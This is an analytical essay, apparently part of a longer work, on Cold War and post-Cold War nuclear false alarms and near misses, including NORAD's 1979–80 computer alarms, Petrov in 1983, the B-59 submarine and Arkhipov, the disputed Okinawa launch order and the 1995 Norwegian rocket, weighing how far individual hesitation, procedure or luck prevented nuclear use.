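GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war, and the sequence of events supports them. Nobody had begun the process of ordering a strike, and even with engines running, an attack would have required several more decisions. Brown shared their confidence in the human safeguards, but told Carter that he considered the computer problem very serious. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

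### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story from these years comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later head of the CIA. Gates writes that Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning by his military assistant, William Odom, who told him that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and asked Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. Odom called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again and reported that no other warning system had detected a launch.

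The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the night-time alarm Gates described to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because the 1980 alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, whereas the 1979 alarm is usually placed in mid-morning. Odom also wrote of having monitored the "eerie" conference call on the night of 3 June. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to 1979, but he may have attached the explanation for that alarm to the 1980 one.

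Whichever date is correct, Brzezinski demanded confirmation and meant to wait only a few minutes for it. The story also qualifies the senators' finding about missile attack conferences, because an adviser could have telephoned the president without one, and by this account Brzezinski nearly did.

### What the 147 and the 3,703 counted

The Hart and Goldwater report counts meetings. Officers at the command posts held a missile display conference, the lowest level of meeting, whenever they had to assess a sensor report. Adding up the report's figures for the eighteen months to June 1980 gives 147 and 3,703, the totals that writers often describe as serious and routine false alarms in the United States.

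| | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The four threat assessment conferences fell on 3 October and 9 November 1979, and on 15 March and 3 June 1980.

The 147 meetings averaged about one every four days, and the routine ones nearly seven a day. In most of the 147, duty officers found no threat. The routine meetings dealt with natural heat sources that resembled a missile's, other harmless detections, and changes to the sensors. They did not cover false messages from computers and communications equipment, which NORAD's staff thought happened two or three times a year but had not recorded before June 1980. The count of routine meetings therefore does not show how often the kind of fault behind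 the November and June alarms occurred.

### When a second sensor exposes the error

Sunlight or a fire can trigger a false alarm in a satellite that detects heat, and the Moon can trigger one in a radar, but the same thing rarely triggers both. If each sensor gave a false sign of attack in one minute out of 10,000, either alone would raise a false alarm about once a week. If their errors were independent, both would raise one in the same minute about once in 190 years.

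A second sensor's failure to detect an attack is evidence of a false alarm only if it should have detected the attack by then. Ground radar picks up an intercontinental missile well after a satellite does, so Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite warning false in 1983, could not have used it to settle the matter at once. The order in which sensors report can also help identify a false alarm. When a radar late in the warning sequence reported an attack in June 1978, Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that the radar's place in the sequence made a real attack very unlikely from the beginning. Officers traced the report to a computer error within seven minutes.

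Data from a second sensor also has to reach the officers by a separate route. In 1980 the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent data directly to all four main command posts, but the northern radars reported only to NORAD. When Omaha's screen showed those radars detecting 2,020 missiles, officers there could check the satellite data themselves, but they had to rely on NORAD to learn what the radars had actually detected.

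On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon produced a high-confidence report that a submarine had launched a missile. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer "technically" should have started a higher-level call to Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Among the American alarms described here, this is the clearest case of a person letting doubt override procedure. The predicted impact was 150 nautical miles out to sea, so waiting would probably have done little harm even if the missile had been real.

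Two days later, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that investigators had not found the cause and that falling space debris looked less likely. Hart and Goldwater later blamed a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. If they were right, a second radar of the same kind might have given the same false warning.

Combining sensors cannot expose an error when the rocket is real and the mistake is about its purpose. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

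### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

Russia faced the same problem fifteen years later, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The radar worked, but its crews had not received the notice of the launch that Norway had sent Russia weeks earlier.

The crews' screens showed a fast, climbing object that resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. A single missile could have started a larger attack, since a warhead exploding high above Russia might have blinded its radars. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. The doubt ended when the radars had tracked the rocket long enough to show that it would land outside Russia, which took between five and eight minutes according to published accounts.

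In 1997, Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, and two co-authors described the incident as alarming. They wrote that the decision came after about eight minutes, only a few minutes before the deadline for a Russian response. On this view, if the rocket had been on a more ambiguous course, or if there had been a crisis with NATO, Yeltsin could have had to decide without knowing whether Russia was under attack. The alarm reached the president even though the Cold War was over and relations were fairly good.

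Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, argued that same year that such fears were exaggerated. In the sceptical view, activating the briefcase connects the leaders to one another but does not trigger a launch. One missile was a poor reason to fire an arsenal, and satellites watching the American silos would have detected a mass launch. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, which may have been partly a display of strength while his army was struggling in Chechnya.

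The sceptics have the better case on how close Russia came to firing, because nobody has produced evidence of a launch order or of forces preparing to carry one out. Blair's argument about time still holds, since the warning took up much of the time available for a decision. There is also no good evidence that anyone in 1995 defied procedure by doubting the warning. The radar crews' ordinary job was to track the object until its destination was clear.

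Norway and Russia tightened their procedures for passing on launch notices afterwards. The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 to share warning data and in 2000 to build a joint centre in Moscow to do so, but it never opened.

### Safeguards that caused alarms

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, found in his 1993 study of American nuclear accidents that safety measures can cause accidents. Each new safeguard adds parts that can fail, and those parts can affect the rest of the system in ways its designers did not foresee. One of his main examples is the bomber patrol over Thule, which had ended the 1961 alarm. In January 1968, a B-52 on that patrol caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the radar and a bomb had produced a nuclear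 explosion, headquarters would have lost contact with Thule and received signs of a nuclear blast, just as it would in a Soviet attack.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit the pattern. The false missile numbers in 1980 appeared in a test message that NORAD sent to reveal broken lines. The November 1979 alarm grew out of a test of software meant to improve the warning system. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan also argued that defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for failures caused by the design of the command system. He thought officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

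His finding means that adding another check does not automatically make a system safer, and that engineers have to consider how the check will look to everyone else when it fails. It does not mean that the safeguards did more harm than good. The patrol over Thule resolved one real alarm, and the disaster the patrol might have caused did not happen. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the known causes of false events but that the events had not stopped.

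Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the controllers had dealt well with bad data, but they also raised the opposite danger, that the controllers might not have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous signals. Officers who spend the first minutes looking for a faulty circuit may miss the missiles that follow. After the second June alarm, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, proposed reducing the need for a fast answer by building forces and a command system that could survive a very large attack. A president could then respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

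## When did one officer's refusal matter?

Vasily Arkhipov's refusal in October 1962 may have changed far more than Stanislav Petrov's in September 1983, though it is harder to establish what Arkhipov did. By most accounts, he helped keep a Soviet submarine captain from using a nuclear torpedo. Petrov, also a Soviet officer, judged a satellite warning false. His actions are fairly certain, but they probably changed less than the legend suggests. Writers often credit each man with saving the world, because so much seemed to be at stake. The duty officer who held back over a radar report in October 1979 is hardly remembered, since little depended on the decision. John Bordne, an American veteran, says a missile crew on Okinawa also questioned an order to launch, but other veterans deny that it happened.

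### Five missiles on a new system

Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early warning satellites. Tensions were high because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), and the United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe.

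The satellite system, called Oko, had formally entered service only in December 1982. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven working satellites in September 1983. They monitored the American missile fields in turn, detecting the heat of rocket engines. A computer processed the data and determined whether to raise an alarm, but the officers could also look at the picture from the sensors.

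Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A red button in front of Petrov flashed the word "Start", and he and his crew spent 15 seconds in shock, according to an interview quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). The system then reported more launches, five in all, and upgraded the alert to a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the sensor picture did not confirm the launches, and Petrov told the command post above his that he considered the alarm false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, write that he decided this in less than five minutes, largely by guessing.

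Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Even in that tense autumn, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, quotes him as describing "a funny feeling in my gut".

Many accounts add that Soviet radars had detected nothing, but the radars would not have detected a real attack until about ten minutes after Petrov decided. His argument that a real attack would involve more missiles wasn't conclusive either, since a few missiles could have opened a larger attack. The sensor picture was probably his best evidence, although it came from the same satellite as the alarm.

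Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reached this conclusion from the position of the satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, almost 32,000 km above the Earth. The satellite viewed the missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb much of the sunlight reflected from the ground. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the Sun were in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight to the satellite through much less air than light from the ground had to cross. As more clouds caught the sun, the computer counted more launches.

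This is a reconstruction, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, over the Atlantic, to watch the same fields from a different angle.

Petrov's superiors praised him at first and, he said, promised him a reward that never came. They later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post. He believed the investigators wanted to blame a person for the faults of a system that the military had rushed into service.

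### What Petrov's report could change

Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he reported that it was false. Nobody had ordered him to do anything irreversible, so he had no such order to refuse. According to Podvig, who has studied Soviet nuclear forces for decades, the computer automatically sent the alarm to the command post of the early-warning army, and it appears to have gone all the way up to the General Staff, so Petrov could not have withheld it. This differs from the popular story, in which he kept the alarm to himself. In a newspaper version posted by the National Security Archive, for example, he decides not to notify his superiors.

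If he had reported the warning as real, several other groups of officers would still have had to believe him. The early-warning army passed its own assessment to the Air Defence Forces, whose command centre reported to the General Staff. The General Staff's duty officer would then have set up a conference call, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

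Even if everyone on that call had believed the attack was real, several steps remained before a launch. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels a launch order would travel through. After that, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the leaders could still have decided not to fire.

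In the late 1960s, Soviet planners considered launch on warning but chose to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Their radars stood on Soviet territory and detected missiles so late that the planners had few alternatives. The planners also needed only a small part of their force to retaliate. By one Soviet estimate, about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and those could destroy 80 targets in the United States. By 1983 the Soviet Union was preparing to fire during an attack, but the procedure still called for waiting until the first warheads had exploded.

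Podvig concludes that the danger was "somewhat exaggerated". He finds no evidence that anyone above Petrov was ready to treat the alarm as real, and he thinks Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised the error without him. The General Staff had seen false alarms before. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the predicted impact, and nobody began the retaliation procedure.

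Podvig is also sceptical about the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Yeltsin claimed to have used his nuclear briefcase during the alarm, but no disinterested source has confirmed this. Some evidence suggests that somebody demonstrated the briefcase to him the next day.

Podvig's account of 1983 is the most careful available, but hardly any Soviet documents on such incidents are public, so it relies on memoirs, interviews and what is known of the procedures. Leaders who believed that missiles were minutes away might not have followed those procedures. Podvig accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning. The preliminary command also carried a risk, because it would have allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Chatham House, a research institute in London, presents the preliminary command as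 the step that Petrov's report may have prevented.

Petrov's report probably made the alarm easier to dismiss. If he had confirmed it, officers who knew less about the satellites could have dismissed it only by overruling the people who ran them. He made a real contribution under great strain, but it was far less than single-handedly preventing a war.

His report could also have done harm if he had been wrong. The General Staff might have held back the preliminary command, which opens the channels for a launch order, until the radars detected the warheads some ten minutes later. By then, warheads from submarines close to the Soviet coast could have reached the command posts.

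### The torpedo on B-59

The Soviet submarine B-59 had unreliable contact with Moscow, so nobody above the captain could check his judgment. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead, and the American sailors hunting the submarines didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes. The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

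In a 1997 talk in Moscow, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov recalled that temperatures on board reached 50°C in the compartments and up to 65°C around the diesels, with carbon dioxide at several times the normal limit and too little drinking water. Sailors fainted, recovered and went back to work. A diesel submarine has to come up regularly to recharge its batteries, and the American tactic, "hunt to exhaustion", was to follow it until it had to do so.

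The Americans also dropped small explosive charges to tell the submarines to surface. On 24 October Washington told Moscow that four or five harmless charges would be the signal. The Soviet captains later said in interviews that the message never reached them, but Peace News, a British pacifist paper, writes that B-59 received it. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the crews below.

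The best-known description of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, the 25-year-old head of the radio interception team on B-59. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, taken from a Russian book published in 2002, he compares the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. After about four hours the Americans dropped something stronger, and the crew thought they were finished. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting that the war might already have started and that "we will die, but we will sink them all".

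Savitsky did not fire. In Orlov's words, he "was able to rein in his wrath", and after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, he decided to surface. Orlov describes an order to prepare the torpedo but not to launch it. He does not describe a vote or say that Arkhipov stood alone against the other two, and he gives Savitsky much of the credit for changing his own mind.

Arkhipov gave a different account. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be sailing on B-59. In his talk, he skipped the crisis underwater and began with the submarine on the surface at night, among an aircraft carrier and nine destroyers. American aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the tower, switched on searchlights and fired their cannon. The light blinded the captain, who could not give orders or understand what was happening. Once his sight returned, he could see that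 the gunfire was aimed past the submarine, not at it.

Arkhipov then said the captain could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking. Once they were under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. "That is war," he said. He mentioned the nuclear torpedo only when quoting the headline of a 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's memories, and he never mentioned any role of his own in calming things down. He hated that article, which he considered part of a campaign to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

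Other officers described what Arkhipov had left out. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky had panicked on the tower, called for a dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, its navigator, gave similar accounts, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used in *Nuclear Folly*. According to Peace News, which draws on Plokhy, the American destroyer *Cony* then apologised by signal lamp for the aircraft's behaviour, and Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw the message and stopped the preparations.

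| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky called for the torpedo | Why he did not use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | aboard B-59 | under water, during the explosions | he mastered his anger, then consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Arkhipov | on the tower with Savitsky | not mentioned | he recovered his sight and saw that the aircraft was firing past them |
| Ketov | on another submarine | on the surface, under the searchlights | a signaller blocked the way down, and Arkhipov called him back |
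| Leonenko and Mikhailov | aboard B-59, but not on the tower | under water, and again on the surface | he decided to surface; later Arkhipov saw the American apology |

Savitsky may well have called for the torpedo twice, which would reconcile most of these versions. They still differ on how far he got. In Ketov's version, the signaller was in Savitsky's way on the ladder, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. In Leonenko's version, as reported by Peace News, Savitsky got down to the control room, the signaller got stuck behind him, and the crew had already opened the torpedo tube.

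American deck logs from 27 October record the practice charges and the surfacing, and a Soviet report from September 1962 sets out the plan to give each submarine a nuclear torpedo. The only accounts of the captain's order come from people's memories. The commanders' draft report to Moscow, from December 1962, mentions no incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders wanted to keep it secret, and interprets Arkhipov's talk as implicit confirmation of the story.

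That reading is reasonable, since Arkhipov himself asked why the submarine had not used its weapons. But Savitsky died before the story came out, and Arkhipov was the only witness to the scene on the tower who had spoken publicly about it. Everyone else who described the scene relied on what others told them or what they heard from below, and by the time most of them spoke, Orlov's version was famous. Some of the other submarine commanders reportedly did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order, though one of those commanders, Ketov, said he did believe it.

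### Whose consent did a launch require?

Accounts of Arkhipov's role usually include a rule about consent. In Wikipedia's version (*Soviet submarine B-59*), a submarine's captain and political officer had to agree before anyone could fire the nuclear torpedo. B-59 also needed Arkhipov's consent because of his position in the brigade, and he alone refused.

Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov describes such a rule, and the oral instructions reported by the Archive were given to the captains. Arkhipov did quote the written rule for conventional weapons, which allowed a captain to use them on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack. He pointed out that whether cannon fire from an aircraft counted as an armed attack depended on how the captain read the situation.

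Any requirement for consent would also have worked only if the officers obeyed it. Podvig notes that submarine crews took custody of their nuclear weapons before they sailed, and that Soviet weapons did not yet have devices like the American coded locks. Three officers who agreed, or a captain whose crew would obey him, could have fired without a code from Moscow.

Arkhipov could have mattered without a formal veto. He held the same rank as Savitsky and a more senior post, so he could call the captain back without insubordination. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, offered reporters a "sound bite" in 2002, that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. That claim depends on a chain of events that nobody can check, from the captain's order to an American response and then to a general war. A more cautious claim is that, if the officers'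 recollections are roughly right, a captain who believed he was at war wanted to prepare a nuclear weapon, and the only people who could stop him were on the same submarine. Svetlana Savranskaya, the Archive's specialist on the submarines, concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban missile crisis* (2005) that the commanders' circumstances might have led them to consider nuclear weapons more than once.

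### The Okinawa claim

Bordne's story is set some hours before B-59 surfaced. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015) was the first news report of it, and a longer version appeared in October 2015 in *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015). Bordne was an airman at one of four launch sites on Okinawa, which was then under American control. The sites held 32 Mace B cruise missiles with warheads of 1.1 megatons each. Eight crews of seven were each responsible for four missiles.

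Bordne says that a routine radio message giving the time and weather ended with a coded launch order before dawn on 28 October 1962 on Okinawa, when it was still the afternoon of 27 October near Cuba. All three parts of the code matched. His captain, William Bassett, was suspicious because American forces were at DEFCON 2, the second-highest alert level, and a launch order was supposed to come only at DEFCON 1. Three of the crew's four targets were also outside the Soviet Union, which made no sense to them in a crisis over Cuba. They also reasoned that if Okinawa were under attack, they should already have felt the explosions.

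Bassett pretended that he had not heard the message clearly and asked for it again. The operations centre repeated the order. Meanwhile a lieutenant at another site, whose targets were all Soviet, told his crew to go ahead. Bordne says Bassett had two armed men sent to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without further authority. Bassett then telephoned the major who had sent the order and demanded either DEFCON 1 or an order to stand down, and the major sent the order to stand down.

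Bordne heard only Bassett's side of most of these calls, and Bassett died in 2011. One other veteran supported the story on condition of anonymity, but the others Ota interviewed had no direct knowledge of a launch order. In *Help with validating historical events* (2015), Bordne appealed to other missile veterans to come forward. Tovish acknowledged that the account had not been definitively confirmed.

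Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, found the account plausible. He knew of two mistaken launch orders, one sent to the crew of a carrier aircraft in 1967 and one sent by Strategic Air Command in the early 1970s. Both orders failed the checks that crews make before acting. They show that headquarters can send a launch order by mistake, but not that a mistaken order has ever passed every check, as this one supposedly did.

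Several veterans of Bordne's own squadron, the 873rd, told a reporter that his claims were false. *Okinawa near nuclear launch* (Perkins and Tritten, 2015), the reporter's correspondence with the head of a veterans' association, mentions four missile veterans who said the incident could not have happened. *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025), which Mindling, a Mace veteran, wrote in January 2016, is the most detailed rebuttal. He had known a version of the story for years but had left it out of a book on these missiles because he could not confirm it. He did not remember hearing about the armed men until 2015.

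Mindling found no record that the Pacific air forces had gone to DEFCON 2. As far as he could establish, only Strategic Air Command did, and the Mace units did not belong to it. He also consulted Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa in 1965 and 1966, who said that crews received no codes in the middle of a shift, had no launch keys and did not know their targets. Bordne said that Bassett had opened one missile's bay door slightly so that the crew could push it the rest of the way by hand, but Mindling replied that the door weighed 100 tons.

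The critics' objections damage Bordne's account. If the missile units were not at DEFCON 2 and the crews did not know their targets, Bassett lacked the two main reasons for suspicion that Bordne gives. However, neither critic was on Okinawa in 1962, and procedures might have changed before Croce arrived. The silence of the other crews is also hard to explain, since an order to all eight would have involved 56 men. Bordne says that an inquest and the major's court martial followed, and both should have left records. Mindling allows that something unusual may have happened on that shift and that Bordne's memory exaggerated it. Without those records, the evidence is too weak to count the incident as a near miss.

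### What gave the officers grounds to doubt

Petrov and Arkhipov each had information beyond the alarm or the explosions. Petrov had an idea of how a nuclear war would begin and knew how new the satellites were, while the computer only checked for signals that resembled a missile's exhaust. If the later accounts are right, Arkhipov could see from the tower of B-59 that the Americans were signalling, while Savitsky was reacting to gunfire and a blinding light.

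Savitsky's mistake is easier to understand given how little he knew. The crews learned about the crisis from snatches of American public radio, and Arkhipov said they didn't realise how close war had been until they got home, when an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive." Savitsky was under water without regular contact with Moscow, so when charges exploded against the hull, he had no way to rule out that war had started.

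Soviet officers also had long experience of bad equipment. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. The order reached about thirty command centres, and officers at all but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. Podvig thinks that this low opinion of the technology and the general belief that a nuclear war would come only after a long crisis both helped people to dismiss false alarms.

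That kind of doubt could lead people to ignore a real alarm, a risk Defence Secretary Brown also saw in the American false alarms. It also weakens as equipment improves, since Petrov would have had less reason to question a system that had worked well for ten years. In October 1962, the belief that war would follow a crisis made Savitsky's fears more credible, because a long crisis had already taken place.

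Each man could voice his doubts without defying a superior. Petrov was in charge of the shift and responsible for assessing alarms, so the command posts above him received his opinion as an official report. Arkhipov's post in the brigade allowed him to call Savitsky back. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo, whom Savitsky reportedly summoned, would have found that much harder.

Petrov and Arkhipov also had some time, though neither had much control over the amount. Petrov had a few minutes, and because Soviet practice was to wait for explosions before retaliating, those minutes did not determine whether missiles could be saved. On B-59 the time came down to seconds. Arkhipov recalled that the searchlights came on one to three seconds before the cannon fire and left Savitsky unable to give an order. If Ketov is right, a signaller and his equipment then blocked the ladder long enough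 for Arkhipov to call Savitsky back. On the other three submarines, by the usual account of the rules, a captain needed only his political officer's agreement to fire the nuclear torpedo.

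## Was it hesitation, procedure or luck?

Accounts differ on whether Arkhipov's objection, Savitsky's second thoughts or a signaller on a ladder stopped B-59 from firing its torpedo, and perhaps all three did. Writers usually focus on the officer who objected, but somebody hesitated in nearly every near miss, including those that following a checklist would have ended anyway.

Hesitation deserves credit for preventing a launch only if three conditions are met. The warning or order has to point towards using the weapon. Someone has to hold back more than the rules require. An officer who waits for a second radar reading because the checklist calls for it is following procedure. Finally, the next safeguard would probably have to have failed if that person had gone along.

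The hardest question to judge is whether the next safeguard would have failed, because it concerns events that never happened. Suppose three groups of officers above Petrov each had an independent one-in-ten chance of believing a false alarm. If he had confirmed the alarm, the chance that all three believed it would have been one in a thousand. The real figure would have been higher, because all three would have relied on his report, but nobody can say how much higher.

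| Case | Did the warning or order point towards use? | Did someone hold back further than the rules required? | Would the next safeguard probably have failed? | Credit to hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echoes at Thule, 1960 | Yes | Partly: Slemon asked a question that no rule prescribed | Probably not | Slight |
| Dead telephone lines, 1961 | Indirectly | No: the bomber over Thule was there to check | No | None |
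| B-59, 1962 | Yes, by most accounts | Yes, by most accounts | Quite possibly: nobody outside the submarine could step in | Strong, if the recollections are right |
| Okinawa, 1962 | Only on Bordne's account | Only on Bordne's account | Unclear | None without better evidence |
| Mistaken Soviet alert order, mid-1970s | Towards combat alert, not launch | Yes, at all but one of about thirty command centres | No | Slight |
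| Oregon radar report, October 1979 | Towards a higher-level call | Yes | No | Slight |
| Test data at NORAD, November 1979 | Yes | No | No | None |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Yes | No | No | None |
| Brzezinski's night call, 1979 or 1980 | Yes | Probably: he chose to wait before calling Carter | Probably not | Slight |
| Petrov, 1983 | Yes | Partly: judging alarms was his job | Probably not | Some |
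| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yes | No | No | None |

B-59 is the only case in which hesitation deserves strong credit for preventing the use of nuclear weapons, and the evidence for it is what a few men remembered decades later. Petrov's is the next strongest case. In the others, hesitation made little difference, procedure deserves the credit, or the evidence is too poor to tell.

The test is deliberately strict, and it undercounts caution that has become procedure. Many procedures were introduced because someone had doubts. A duty officer in Omaha who made the extra check required after June 1980 would score nothing in the table, although a sceptical officer might have made the same check unprompted a year earlier.

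### The dispute over luck

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report by Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams and colleagues, lists thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which misjudgement or error nearly led to nuclear use. The report concludes that "the world has, indeed, been lucky". It argues that deterrence is not the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war, because individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

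Four of their thirteen incidents are the alarms of November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995, and disobedience explains none of them well.

The Penkovsky signal fits their argument better. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning that a Soviet attack was imminent: two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. In November 1962, after Penkovsky's arrest, Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, received the calls. According to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), Cowell decided on his own judgement not to pass the warning on. That was real hesitation, but it probably changed little, because officials in London and Washington would have looked for other signs of an attack before acting on the calls. If the warning had been genuine,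 they would have lost time they badly needed.

During the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, saw signs that Soviet forces were raising their readiness and chose not to raise the American alert in response. Soviet leaders feared that such an exercise might hide a surprise attack, and a matching alert could have seemed to confirm that fear. A later review, quoted by Chatham House, found that Perroots "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody can establish what Soviet leaders would have done if he had raised the alert.

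Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, has since argued that people mistake outcomes nobody controlled for successful crisis management, and so become overconfident about the next crisis. Luck in this sense can coexist with hesitation. Arkhipov's objection may have been genuine and decisive, but it was still luck that he was on B-59 and not on one of the other three submarines. A related problem is what psychologists call noise: experts given the same information reach different conclusions, sometimes for reasons as trivial as the time of day. Chatham House applies this idea to nuclear decisions. If hesitation depends on who is on duty, a government that relies on it is relying partly on luck.

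The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) rejects the luck thesis in *“On the brink”—really?*. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and twelve technical incidents, and rated them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of nuclear alarmism, and writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

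Both camps give people much of the credit, but they disagree about whether the caution was exceptional or what most trained officers would have shown. One test is whether a different officer in the same position would have done the same thing. In the American computer alarms, another officer almost certainly would have, since officers at several command posts quickly came to doubt the data. The closest case to a repeated trial is the mistaken Soviet alert order of the mid-1970s, which officers at all but one of the command centres recognised as an error.

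That result supports Tertrais, since it suggests that doubt was the normal response. It would be less reassuring if the order had been to launch, because even one command centre firing by mistake would have been a catastrophe, while the Soviet system could tolerate one going on alert by mistake.

Tertrais has the better case on the technical alarms, but a weaker one on Cuba. In *The Missiles of 1962*, Katzenstein (2025) describes a crisis in which many layers of both militaries could affect the outcome and a malfunctioning organisation could have started a war by accident. Kennedy and Khrushchev were careful, but they could not restrain a captain who had lost contact with Moscow.

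### What a surviving world can show

Everyone in this dispute is arguing from the absence of nuclear war since 1945, which is some evidence about the risk, but less than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44%. At 5% a year, it would be under 2%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of 5% a year but very little evidence against a risk of 1%.

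The same arithmetic applies to single incidents. If each of the thirteen Chatham House cases had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all of them would still have been about one in four. For the 49 events that Tertrais examined, it would have been about one in 170. A longer list of close calls therefore makes it less likely that every one of them was very close.

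These calculations assume that somebody would have been left to record a failure. A general nuclear war might have killed most of the people who would now be studying the question, so researchers alive to look would find no such war on record, however likely one had been. This selection effect is weaker for smaller disasters, so the record is better evidence about isolated accidents than about all-out war. If a submarine had fired one nuclear torpedo, or a single missile had gone off by mistake, many historians would probably have survived to write about it.

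The archives are also incomplete. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more cases than the ones they describe, and that Britain and the United States look accident-prone partly because they release more information. Very little is public about incidents in China or North Korea. Officers also leave things out, as the Soviet submarine commanders may have done in their reports to Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis.

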